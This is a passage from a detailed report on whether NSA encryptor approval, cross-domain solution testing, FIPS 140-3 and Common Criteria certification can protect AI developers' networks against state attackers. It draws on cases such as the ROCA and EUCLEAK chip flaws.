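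Buyers usually meet the rule by choosing products from two manufacturers. The NSA also accepts two products from one manufacturer if the manufacturer can document that their code, cryptographic libraries, chips and development teams are sufficiently separate. By September 2026 the agency had approved five such pairs, from KLC Group, Curtiss-Wright and Samsung. All five encrypt stored data, not network traffic.

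Two manufacturers count as independent without having to document what they share. They may use the same open-source library or buy chips from the same supplier, so the rule is only a rough test of independence.

An agency that wants to connect classified networks in two cities over a leased line could install two devices at each site, a Juniper SRX1600 gateway running Junos OS 23.4R1 as the inner encryptor and a Cisco Catalyst 8500 router running IOS-XE 17.15 as the outer one. NIAP certified the Juniper in March 2025 and the Cisco in September 2025, and the NSA lists both as gateways for IPsec, a standard protocol for encrypted tunnels.

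A file leaving the first city reaches the Juniper device, which encrypts each packet and wraps it in a new one addressed to the matching Juniper device in the other city. A short cable carries the new packets to the Cisco device, which encrypts them again with different keys and sends them over the leased line. At the far end, the Cisco device removes the outer layer of encryption and the Juniper device removes the inner one. Someone who taps the leased line has to break both layers to read the file.

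If a foreign intelligence service has a zero-day that lets it run its own code on the Cisco router, it can see the traffic between the two boxes, but Juniper's software still encrypts that traffic. The service can now attack the Juniper gateway from the router, but it needs a second, different flaw to get in. A flaw in the Juniper product alone doesn't help until the service has got past the Cisco router.

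Two layers help less against a weakness they share. Both devices would rely on the same published algorithms, so a breakthrough against one of those algorithms could open both tunnels. The NSA expects to move to algorithms that resist quantum computers, and it advises customers with long-lived intelligence data to ask about using symmetric keys, which are less vulnerable to quantum computers.

A state with OC5 resources is harder to stop because it may already hold zero-days for both products. If it had a 90% chance of having an attack ready for each product, there would still be an 81% chance that it could get through two independent layers. It would, however, use up two valuable tools instead of one and give the defenders two chances to notice.

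Besides the two encryptors, the installation needs equipment to issue certificates, filter traffic and manage the devices. According to an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications, it needs at least half a dozen components, each of which needs CSfC approval.

### How long the NSA routes take

The NSA appears to publish no duration for Type 1 certification, and its ten-step description sets no time limits. Public contract or programme records that date both the start of work on an encryptor and its certification are also hard to find. The closest official indication is from 2012, when the NSA promoted CSfC as something agencies could field "in months, not years", which implies that the usual alternative took years. An article in Military Embedded Systems, which Curtiss-Wright republishes, calls Type 1 certification "often very lengthy", but Curtiss-Wright sells products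 on the CSfC list and benefits from the comparison.

For CSfC products, the NSA says a NIAP evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180, though evaluations in other countries may take longer. The limit doesn't include the manufacturer's preparation time. Customers who choose products already on the CSfC list don't have to wait for an evaluation. Registration follows, and its length depends on the paperwork, the number of departures from the capability package and the priority of the mission.

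Manufacturers of Type 1 equipment argue that speed is not the only consideration. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *High Assurance Encryption Secures Your Critical Missions* warns that CSfC leaves the customer responsible for registration, configuration and maintenance, and that two layers of encryption add cost and network latency. The company sells the single-device alternative, but its description of the customer's workload is consistent with the NSA's own account of who is responsible for each task.

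### FIPS 140-3 and its queue

Private companies without a government sponsor can seek certification under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. A module may be a whole appliance, a chip or a software library that handles encryption for a larger product. A laboratory tests the module, and a joint programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issues the certificate, as atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* explains.

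The tests check that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, manages and erases keys properly, controls who may operate it, checks itself for errors, and stops if it finds any. The requirements get stricter across four levels.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms and production-grade parts; no physical protection beyond that |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; operators authenticate by role |
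| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases exposed keys when someone opens it; operators authenticate individually; protected paths for entering secret keys |
| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; multi-factor authentication |

A buyer needs to check what a certificate covers as well as its level. NIST's *Modules in Process List* of 24 November 2026 includes whole Cisco routers and a Juniper module whose name refers only to a MACsec component, the part that encrypts an Ethernet link. A validated component inside a router doesn't make the router validated. Levels can also differ within one certificate. Apple's key store for its own chips is in the queue for validation at Level 2 overall, with physical security at Level 3.

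Even at Level 3, FIPS 140-3 validation mainly tests whether a module conforms to the standard. It doesn't include a search by a team with state-level skills for flaws in the network software around the module, and it has no counterpart to the NSA's TEMPEST rules.

NIST's queue for validating cryptographic modules was very long until recently. From 2022, when the programme began accepting modules, to February 2024, 19 completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme then issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These last two years instead of the normal five, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*.

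The list still had 236 modules in September 2025, and the programme had issued only seven validations in August and September, according to slides by Lawlor (2025) of the testing laboratory Lightship Security. He reported that the programme aimed to have a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by the middle of 2026.

The security engine of an Amazon server card joined the list on 24 May 2025 and waited 329 days for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*. The review and exchange of comments then took only 48 days. An Intel network component waited 250 days from June 2025 and then spent 91 days in review and comments, as sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* shows. A Rocky Linux library that joined in February 2025 was still waiting 274 days later, according to sec-certs' *Rocky Linux 8 and 9 GnuTLS Cryptographic Module*.

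Waits for review shortened in 2026. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May, according to its announcement, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026). By 18 November the reviewers had reached the comment stage, so the wait and first review together took no more than six months. NIST's November list had 182 modules in process, and only 12 of the 174 named ones were waiting for a review to start. Eight of the 12 had been waiting less than a month. The other four were SK hynix storage drives that had been waiting since 2025. NIST doesn't explain why, but a review can't begin until the laboratory has paid a fee.

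Commercial sources still quote longer times. *FIPS 140-3*, from the security vendor Keyfactor, gives 18 to 30 months from start to certificate. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives the same range and adds that the cost can easily exceed $200,000 and that modules wait nearly two years for review. The November list doesn't support that wait, at least for modules entering the queue now. The overall range is more plausible because it includes the design work and laboratory testing done before submission.

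### Type 1 or FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for an SL5 network

In the SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft, the *Security Architecture Overview* sets FIPS 140-3 Level 3 as the minimum standard for the encryptors that connect an AI developer's sites. It also requires a second encryptor from another supplier, citing the NSA's "Rule of Two." The draft's *Open Questions* include whether Level 3 is enough to stop the attacker the draft is meant to defend against or whether the links need Type 1 equipment.

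The argument for Type 1 certification is that SL5 is meant to protect against the most capable states, and the NSA knows more than a commercial laboratory about how such states attack encryptors. Type 1 certification also covers emissions and the route from factory to customer. RAND's benchmark for SL5 is protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence, and the government would not accept a Level 3 certificate alone to protect such material. Commercial products that protect classified data must be on the CSfC components list.

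Level 3 has the advantage of being available to companies. They can choose among many suppliers, which makes the two-supplier rule easier to follow, and they can control their own keys. They don't need a government account, and having a foreign office or non-American staff causes fewer problems. The tests are public, so an AI company can judge what a certificate is worth. With Type 1, the company would depend on an agency that publishes neither its requirements nor its findings and may decline to supply the company.

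The answer partly depends on what passes through the encryptors. The draft limits how much data may leave over the network, so large transfers between the areas that hold weights would travel on encrypted physical media. An attacker who broke the link's encryption might therefore see valuable research but not a full set of weights. The greater danger is that an attacker takes over the encryptor and uses it to enter the network. Level 3 does little to test for that because it focuses on the cryptography and the enclosure.

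A company without access to Type 1 equipment could get more assurance by choosing two products from the CSfC list that also have Level 3 validation and following the published design for connecting sites. NIAP's tests cover the network protocols as well as the cryptography, and the NSA has screened the manufacturers. But the company could not register the installation for the NSA to check, because registration is for national security systems. It also would not see the classified risk assessments.

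The task force leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a state, "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series". If none can, Type 1 certification of each encryptor may not be enough to secure such a link.

### No category for a GPU

None of the 25 categories on the NSA's components list of September 2026 is for GPUs or other AI accelerators. The nearest is "General Purpose Compute Platform", which appears to be for whole computers and had no products. The list also doesn't mention cluster software, although the NSA accepts open-source components if they have a responsible sponsor and a plan for evaluation and maintenance.

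A new category would not be enough, because no capability package includes a role for a GPU. Three of the four packages protect data crossing a network, and the fourth protects stored data while a device is switched off or its user has not logged in. AI servers run around the clock, and the GPU needs the weights decrypted to calculate with them. CSfC has no approved design for protecting data while it is being processed.

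Type 1 certification is for encryption equipment, so it doesn't fit a GPU as a whole either. FIPS 140-3 could cover the part of a GPU that encrypts data, as it does for other data-centre chips. Besides Amazon's server card, NIST's November list includes a Microsoft cryptographic library for a data processing unit, a chip that handles network and storage traffic. The list includes no NVIDIA module, but it covers only pending work, so NVIDIA may hold earlier certificates. Validating the GPU's encryption engine would not cover the driver or the rest of the firmware, which contain most of the code.

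## Laboratory testing of cross-domain solutions

NSA-approved encryptors protect traffic crossing an untrusted line. A cross-domain solution is riskier because it connects networks that the government otherwise keeps apart, such as the US military's Secret network, SIPRNet, and an unclassified network. The US government has these devices tested in laboratories it certifies, under an office inside the NSA.

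### What a cross-domain solution does

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a briefing by a US Defense Department official (Adam, 2024), divides the devices into three types. An access solution, the most numerous type, lets someone at a classified desk use a computer on a less sensitive network. It sends keystrokes and mouse movements to that computer and screen images back, but no files cross. A transfer solution moves data between the networks, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way. A multilevel solution stores data of several classifications together, with a label on each item, and usually works with a transfer solution that changes the labels.

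The filter in a transfer solution checks the content of each item for malicious code when data moves up to the classified network, and for secrets when data moves down. Some designs add one-way hardware, such as the data diodes certified at EAL7. Without a diode, an attacker who takes over the filter may have a return path. The filter is still needed because a diode passes malicious files as readily as harmless ones.

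Adam contrasts cross-domain solutions with firewalls. A firewall usually connects networks at the same security level and blocks selected traffic on a connection that is open by default. A cross-domain solution allows specific transfers between networks that are normally kept separate. It extracts the content from network packets, checks it, and passes on only what the rules allow, without forwarding the packets themselves. Adam considers commercial or NIAP testing sufficient for a firewall, but a cross-domain solution needs government-run testing.

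A flaw in one of these devices is dangerous because a classified network depends heavily on being unreachable from outside for its security. The computers inside run a lot of ordinary software, with flaws that outsiders could exploit if they had a path to it. An attacker who takes over the device gains a path to the whole network, including the parts that belong to organisations that never bought a cross-domain solution. If the attacker already has malware inside, a flaw in the filter can let it send secrets out.

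Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), a department-level committee, or a group acting for it, must authorise each use of a cross-domain solution, so the organisation that wants the connection can't accept the risk alone.

### The office and Raise the Bar

The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO) has operated since 2017 and formally replaced an earlier office in February 2019. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, it writes the security requirements for cross-domain solutions, oversees the testing programme, and researches threats to the devices. A 2022 presidential memorandum confirmed the office's national role and required agencies to keep an inventory of their cross-domain solutions, as GovConWire's *Biden Memo Seeks to Improve Cybersecurity of DoD, IC National Security Systems* (2022) reported.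 A 2026 memorandum, NSPM-12, has the NSA's director set requirements for cross-domain capabilities, according to ExecutiveGov.

The office's requirements, called Raise the Bar, apply to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and to every one sold for export. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) attributes the requirements to deficiencies in how past devices were developed, deployed and used.

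The NSA distributes the full text through Intelink, a government network, so outsiders know the requirements mostly in outline. Suppliers often summarize the rules for filtering with the acronym RAIN, for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Redundant means that more than one filter checks each item, and always invoked means that every item goes through the filters every time. Independent means that the filters are separate implementations, so one programming mistake should not defeat them all, which is also the reasoning behind the NSA's rule of two encryptors. Non-bypassable means that no route leads around the filters.

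For the filters to be non-bypassable, the part of the device that faces the less trusted network has to be isolated from the part that faces the classified one, so that an attacker who breaks into the first still has to get through the filters. Hardware such as a one-way link can enforce this isolation more reliably than software, and a filter on a programmable chip has no general-purpose operating system to attack. The office has a separate set of technical requirements for one-way taps and diodes.

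The Army dates the revised strategy to November 2017, and Eclypsium, a security vendor, dates the first requirements to 2018. The edition that Adam listed in February 2024 was version 4.1, the "2021 baseline release", from July 2022. He described the requirements as updated annually, but that edition was already 19 months old.

Outsiders can't compare the editions clause by clause, but they can see that the office's program has expanded. By 2024 the office also had requirements for the networks on which suppliers develop and test their devices, and a certification process for the offices that advise agencies on buying them. The 2018 edition also set timelines for development and deployment, so a device could meet the requirements in stages.

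### Sponsor and readiness

An agency that needs a cross-domain device first goes to its cross-domain support office, which asks whether it needs one at all and whether an existing one would do. According to the *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* from DISA, the agency that runs the Defense Department's networks, the department suspended new "point-to-point" devices in October 2018. An organisation buys and runs these devices for itself, and the department told its components to use shared services instead where possible. Access devices and devices for vehicles or combat conditions follow easier rules, and other buyers may need an exemption.

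A supplier with a new product therefore needs an agency that wants it and can't use an already approved product. Adam tells programmes to expect a new device to take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars. He recommends modifying an existing device where possible, which is usually cheaper and faster.

The second part of *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, by the supplier Owl Cyber Defense, gives the fullest public account of the next steps. A supplier writes design documents that map its device to Raise the Bar and to two sets of government security controls. The documents can go through several rounds of revision, and Owl says this phase is typically the longest. The laboratories charge a fee, which a sponsoring agency or military branch often pays.

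The NCDSMO then assigns a certified laboratory that has relevant experience and a free slot. Testing may still be delayed if the device is not ready or if the sponsor has approved the funding but not yet paid it.

Adam divides the laboratory process into five phases: request, scheduling and funding, planning, execution, and finalization. In the planning phase, laboratory staff review the documentation, write an assessment plan, and visit the developer. Two reviews then determine whether the laboratory and the device are ready. The device goes to the laboratory only after these reviews, and the testers receive training on it.

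The testers therefore have the device, the software design documents and some of the developer's time. Neither Adam nor Owl mentions source code, so it is unclear whether the laboratories routinely read it, as Common Criteria evaluators do at EAL6.

### The lab-based security assessment

In a full lab-based security assessment (LBSA), testers examine every feature of the device, including those the sponsor doesn't plan to use, and concentrate on anything new or changed. They check the device against the requirements and then try to break into it, following standards set by the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The NSA conducts or oversees the penetration testing of new technology.

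The public documents don't list the attacks. The obvious attacks on a transfer solution are sending malformed data to crash the filter, hiding forbidden content inside a permitted format, looking for a route around the filter, and breaking in through the administrator's controls. Testers would also want to know whether the device stops passing data when a part fails. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* lists secure failure, secure administration and self-protection among the features of such devices.

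In the first part of its series, Owl Cyber Defense contrasts this with Common Criteria, whose requirements it calls relatively minimal. This somewhat overstates the difference, because governments write protection profiles too. But a supplier can't use its security target to narrow an LBSA, because government requirements and a particular mission determine what is tested.

The main result of testing is a rating of the device's technical risk, which officials later combine with other risks. The laboratory briefs the supplier and then the government. The supplier fixes the problems the testers found, and the laboratory runs a regression assessment on the fixes.

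The test results are not public. *vCDS*, a paper by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, including co-authors from the US Air Force, objects that outsiders cannot verify the specifications or test results of existing devices. It also says that the devices rest on trusted computing bases without formal proofs. The paper proposes a rival design on the formally verified seL4 kernel, which gave the researchers a reason to stress these gaps. The secrecy does serve a purpose, since a detailed report of a device's weaknesses would help anyone attacking the networks behind it.

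Owl says the assessment takes six to nine months. Adam gives no standard length, because the office determines the scope, length and funding of each test when it receives the request. There is no published standard fee for the same reason.

### From the baseline list to a live connection

A device that passes testing can join the baseline list, from which agencies are supposed to buy, but listing is a separate step. Owl Cyber Defense announced in *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* that its voice and video device had passed and was still "awaiting listing".

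A listed device still needs permission for each place it will operate, because the laboratory tested it without the networks it will join. Under DISA's process, the agency documents the connection and plans a site-based security assessment, in which staff test the installed device with its real settings and the systems around it. The agency normally gets two weeks of testing within a 90-day window and can ask for more.

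Several organizations contribute to the risk rating. The agency's support office rates the harm a leak of the data would cause and most of the factors that affect the likelihood of an attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency rates the partner at the other end, and DISA rates the threat from the wider network. A connection to an ally's network can therefore get a worse rating than a connection between two American networks that uses the same device.

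Three boards may then consider the case:

- The Cross Domain Technical Advisory Board reviews the rating and recommends ways to reduce the risk.
- The Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group (DSAWG), with members from the military services and agencies, approves cases within an agreed range of risk.
- The department's Information Security Risk Management Committee decides riskier cases and most new point-to-point devices.

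The first two meet monthly, and support offices must submit cases to the advisory board 14 days before a meeting. According to an older DISA FAQ, the DSAWG is "the community jury for evaluating risk", and each presenter gets 15 minutes, plus 15 for discussion. The members read the papers beforehand, but they rely heavily on the laboratory and the support offices for technical judgement.

The support office can review the site test results and let operation begin if the boards approved the device before the test and the department has used the technology before. A technology new to the department has to go back to the boards. Connections to networks for compartmented intelligence follow the intelligence agencies' own rules.

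Approval can last up to three years, but DISA normally issues the authorization for no more than one year and reissues it after an annual review. The owner must show that the configuration still matches the approved one. A change to the device can require repeating part of the process. The 2015 policy also requires an inspection in the first year of operation and every three years afterwards.

The published times cover different parts of the path, so they are easy to misread:

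| Stage | Time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and fielding a new device | At least 2 to 5 years | Millions of dollars | Adam |
| Lab-based assessment | 6 to 9 months | Set case by case; a sponsor often pays | Owl Cyber Defense; Adam on fees |
| Approval for one connection | About 6 months on average, in an old estimate | Not published | DISA |
| Site-based assessment | 2 weeks within a 90-day window | Not published | DISA |
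| Period of approval | Up to 3 years, with annual review | Not published | DISA |

DISA's official six months is for accrediting a connection and Owl's six to nine months is for testing a product, so the similar figures don't confirm each other. Owl says the whole process takes "months or years", which is compatible with Adam's longer estimate. Owl sells devices that have passed the test, so it benefits when buyers think the test is long and hard. But it has also been through the test, and no official figure contradicts its account.

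### When the requirements rise

A device that meets the requirements when it joins the baseline list can fall short a few years later. The 2015 policy provides for a "sunset list" of products near the end of their approved life. Owners can keep using these products but must replace them by a date agreed with the department's risk committee. They must also file a replacement plan, and the cross-domain office reports on progress every quarter.

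An agency with an unusual need can ask for a letter of exception to keep operating a device that isn't on the baseline list. DISA's guide also allows the DSAWG to approve continued use of a sunset device at its annual review if the senior committee has already approved the case. Such allowances make sense for a device on a ship or aircraft, where removal might take years. But they also mean that some devices in service don't meet the current requirements, and the public can't tell how many.

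Suppliers therefore have to keep developing a product that has already passed. Adam warns agencies that they have to maintain a cross-domain solution after installing it, because operating systems lose support and new threats appear. He says that building the device in hardware can greatly reduce these long-term costs for many weapon systems.

### A fixed message and an arbitrary file

How hard it is to test a transfer solution depends largely on what it has to let through. Suppose a Secret network sends position reports to an ally's network. Each report is exactly 29 characters long and holds five numbers: a track number, latitude, longitude, altitude and time.

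A filter for these reports can run its checks one after another, in what Owl calls a linear pipeline. It rejects anything that isn't 29 characters long, then anything with a letter where a digit should be, then any report with a number outside its permitted range. Finally, it writes a new report from the five numbers and discards the original, so nothing else in the original can cross.

Testers can't try every possible 29-character message, but no field changes the meaning of another, so they can test each field separately with its lowest and highest permitted values, values just outside that range, and a stray letter. About thirty cases would exercise every decision the filter makes. The code might be a few hundred lines long, which is short enough to read in full, prove correct, or build as a circuit. A second team could write an independent version with little effort.

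The filter still can't stop every leak. Malware on the Secret network could hide data in the last two digits of the latitude and longitude, moving each position by only about a kilometre. That gives 10,000 combinations, or about 13 bits per report. At one report a second, the malware could send out roughly 144 kilobytes a day, enough for a long document. The testers can calculate this maximum rate in advance, and the owner can lower it by rounding the positions or sending fewer reports.

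Now suppose users want to send any file they like. A PDF can contain images, fonts, scripts, compressed data and other files, which can contain further files. The meaning of later parts of the file depends on earlier parts, so testers can't check the pieces separately. The filter also needs code to interpret every format it accepts, and a carefully malformed file might exploit that code to take over the filter.

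Hidden data is also much harder to limit. Changing one bit in each pixel of a 12-megapixel photograph would hide 1.5 megabytes, about ten times what the position reports could leak in a day. The Defense Department requires human review of files where a device's own checks are too limited, but a reviewer would not notice the altered pixels. Converting each document to a plain low-resolution image removes scripts and some of the hidden data, but it also removes features that users may need, such as working formulas in a spreadsheet.

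The approval process is already shorter for narrow uses. DISA has a "very low risk" category for transfer systems whose source poses little threat, such as satellite positioning signals, network time and isolated sensors. These systems usually skip two of the four approval phases. Shared services can also add a customer through a shorter process if the new connection uses the same device, pair of networks, type of data and filter version.

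## How much a certificate says about resistance to a state attacker

Neither the NSA nor the cross-domain laboratories publish how strong an attacker a product must withstand. Common Criteria evaluators use a public points table, so outsiders can check which attackers a certificate covers.

### How evaluators score an attack

The table is in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB) manual that laboratories follow. The official Common Criteria portal lists the manual with a set of mandatory corrections. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of its own version.

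When evaluators find a possible attack on a product, they score its difficulty on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for two weeks; 4 for a month; 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman; 3 for a proficient person; 6 for an expert; 8 for experts in several different fields |
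| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information; 3 for information shared under non-disclosure agreements; 7 for information limited to certain teams at the developer; 11 for information known to a few individuals |
| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited or unnecessary; 1 for less than a day; 4 for less than a month; 10 for a month or more |
| Equipment | 0 for standard; 4 for specialised; 7 for bespoke; 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment |

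An attack that scores up to 9 points needs only "basic" attack potential. The higher grades are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13 points), "moderate" (14 to 19), "high" (20 to 24) and "beyond high" (25 or more). The highest possible total is 57.

An example in the manual from the bottom of the scale is a terminal that users unlock with a short number. A layman could guess the number in about 42 hours, so the attack is rated at one or two points.

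At EAL6 and EAL7, which require resistance to "high" attack potential, a product fails if evaluators find any working attack that scores 24 or less. If the only working attacks they find score 25 or more, the product passes, and the flaws behind those attacks stay in it as known "residual" vulnerabilities.

### A state operation on the points scale

Suppose an operation against an encryptor lasts more than six months (19 points) and uses experts in several fields (8). The team has design details that only a few of the manufacturer's employees know (11) and builds its own equipment (7):

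19 + 8 + 11 + 7 = 45.

If the team also needs a month or more of access to the device, the total is 55. Both scores are far above 25, so an EAL7 certificate gives no assurance that the encryptor would resist this operation.

Much weaker attackers can reach 25 too. One expert who spends seven months on a product, using public documents, ordinary equipment and a copy bought on the open market, scores 25 (19 for time and 6 for expertise). A team with several kinds of expert, sensitive documents and bespoke equipment scores 24 if it finishes in two weeks and 26 if it takes a month. The operations that RAND considers almost routine for the top cyber powers, with 100 people working for a year, score at least 27 before counting any points for stolen documents or custom tools.

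SL5's attacker is therefore well outside what the certificate covers. The scale also can't measure how far outside, because its top grade is "beyond high". A thousand people score no higher for expertise than a handful of specialists in different fields, and the scale gives no points for money.

Another problem is that the time score includes the time needed to find a flaw, so one that takes seven months to find and ten minutes to use earns the full 19 points. But a state has to find the flaw only once and can then use it at every site that has the same product. AI systems that find flaws quickly would also lower the scores of attacks that evaluators had considered out of reach.

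According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators are not expected to test for vulnerabilities that would require a stronger attacker than the evaluation assumes, or to work out whether anyone could exploit them.

The manual describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for particular technologies. Laboratories that test smartcard chips have their own version of the table. According to CCUF (2026), the Common Criteria users' forum, ISO is also working on how to apply attack potential to deep learning. The manual warns that flaws can be easier to exploit together than their separate scores suggest. It also excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis, although evaluators check that the product implements its algorithms correctly.

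A Common Criteria certificate alone can't show that one of SL5's eight layers would hold by itself against an OC5 attacker. Some certified products may still resist a state. A data diode, for example, may well resist an attacker with any budget because of its physical design, which a buyer can examine without the score.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

A certificate should at least mean that a product resists attackers below the 25-point threshold. Two flaws in chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, show that a certified product can fail to meet even this standard.

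Researchers disclosed the first, ROCA, in 2017. Infineon's cryptographic library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, that were much easier to break than they should have been. An attacker needed only the public half of the key, which its owner gives out freely. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec 2017) estimated that the flaw was in at least tens of millions of devices.

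The library was in products with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and in others validated under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that helped find ROCA, dates the flaw in certified devices to 2012 or earlier. Evaluators therefore missed it for at least five years.

The attack was cheap for a state. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), from the EU institutions' computer emergency team, estimated that attacking a 2048-bit key on rented computers would take at most 17 days and cost at most $40,300, and half that on average. The maximum cost is about 1/25,000 of an OC5 budget.

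ROCA also shows how much a score can depend on what the evaluator counts. Seventeen days is worth 4 points, an expert 6, and a large group of networked computers 4, so using the flaw scores 14, or "moderate". If finding the flaw took more than six months and the evaluator counts that time, the total is 29, or "beyond high". These scores are rough because chip laboratories use their own table. But an evaluator who knew about the flaw and counted the discovery time might have been able to pass the chip.

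EUCLEAK, a flaw made public in 2024, was in another part of Infineon's library, the code for a common type of digital signature. One step of the calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret values, so an attacker with the device in a laboratory could measure the differences and recover the signing key. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found the flaw and demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device used to log in to accounts.

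The chip family in the YubiKey can reach EAL6+, according to the manufacturer's description reproduced in Roche's *EUCLEAK*. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels, by its discoverer's count. A central purpose of such evaluations is to defend against someone who measures a chip in a laboratory, so the evaluators can't easily argue that the attack was out of scope.

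Germany's BSI had certified some products that contained the flaw. They had to be recertified because they met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

Both flaws matter to data centres because Infineon's library also runs on trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that help to check a server's firmware when it starts. ROCA and EUCLEAK each affected some TPMs. TPM-Fail, a separate timing flaw disclosed in 2019, affected a certified TPM from STMicroelectronics. Chips that check a server at startup are among the parts of an AI data centre best suited to high-level certification, but evaluators have still missed serious flaws in them.

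After a flaw becomes public, owners can struggle to find out whether their products have it. In June 2017 a notice to EU governments named two products with the ROCA flaw. Estonia's government learned only in early September that its national identity cards had it too, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

The certificates would not have been much help. Researchers later traced references from the two products' certificates to the chips inside them, and from those chips to more than 100 other certificates. The Estonian card's certificate was not among them, because the card used a different chip with the same library.

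### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

Two flaws can't show how secure certified products are in general. The best attempt to measure this is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the public certificate database of the same name. It covered 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them active, and used software to match product names and versions against the US National Vulnerability Database. In a sample of 100 certificates checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

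Researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. But their software could match only 684 certificates to any product in a vulnerability database. About 53% of those had a known vulnerability, but products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them. The true share could be almost anywhere between 7% and 53%.

The flaws were of ordinary kinds. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and the second most common was failure to check input properly. Janovsky and colleagues found a similar mix in open-source software.

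About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified. This doesn't prove that evaluators overlooked them, since the certified version may already have included the fix. The public documents often don't show whether it did.

The team then tested whether a higher level goes with fewer or less serious flaws. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

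| | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Strictness of vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Developer's control of changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Procedure for fixing flaws after sale | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |

Products with a higher EAL therefore did not tend to have fewer known vulnerabilities, but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe. Janovsky and colleagues overstate the relationship with severity when they call it strong, because a correlation of −0.28 means that the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings.

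Even this may not be an effect of the evaluation. Products at higher levels tend to be smaller, do less and have fewer outside connections, any of which could make a flaw less severe. They are also harder for independent researchers to obtain. The database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, and a state that finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

The results also provide little evidence about the top levels. The team left out smartcards, the largest group of products at EAL6+, because their makers seldom report flaws to the database. It had only two distinct vulnerabilities for all certified smartcards, including ROCA.

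### What can be said for evaluation

Both flaws were in functions that customers had good reason to think evaluators had checked. Defenders of certification can fairly reply that the flaws left much of each product's security intact. ROCA weakened only the RSA keys that the library generated, so keys made elsewhere were safe. EUCLEAK requires physical access, which makes it less of a threat to a chip inside a guarded data centre than to a device on a keyring.

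A better argument is that evaluation makes attacks take more work. In 2021 NinjaLab recovered a key from Google's Titan security key, which contains an NXP chip. Its researchers wrote that attacking such a chip directly is usually very hard, and they first had to find a more accessible product that ran the same cryptographic code. Devices with weaker defenses often fall to much simpler methods. The extra work would probably deter most criminals, but a state has the resources to do it and can use the result many times.

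Without evaluation, certified products might also have had more flaws, or more severe ones. The public reports leave out problems that developers fixed during evaluation, so outsiders see the flaws that evaluation missed but almost none of those it caught. Flaws are less severe in products certified at higher levels, which is consistent with evaluation helping. But Janovsky and colleagues compared certified products only with one another, so their results can't show how the same products would have done without evaluation.

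They are more critical of the laboratories, which depend on fees from the manufacturers they judge and run confidential tests that nobody else can repeat. This is a good reason to want an examiner whom the manufacturer doesn't pay, such as the NSA, which carried out the final round of attacks on INTEGRITY-178B.

### Three ways a certificate misleads

ROCA and EUCLEAK are the clearest cases of evaluators missing a flaw. A customer could not have detected either flaw by reading the security target and certification report more carefully, because those documents described the protection the product was supposed to have.

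Adding a second manufacturer's product, as the NSA's two-layer rule encourages, would not always have helped with ROCA, because two devices from different brands could easily have contained the same Infineon library. The sec-certs software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 may be unaffected, since one certificate can mention another for many reasons.

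**The claim was too narrow.** A certificate may be accurate while the customer assumes it covers more than it does. A certified cryptographic toolbox from Atmel had two sets of functions for the same calculations, one secure and one fast. Its security target stated that the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. A smartcard built on the toolbox leaked its keys through one of a group of flaws called Minerva. The researchers who found the leak think the card's software probably used the fast functions by mistake. The toolbox met its narrow claim, but the card had its own certificate, and the card's evaluators missed the leak.

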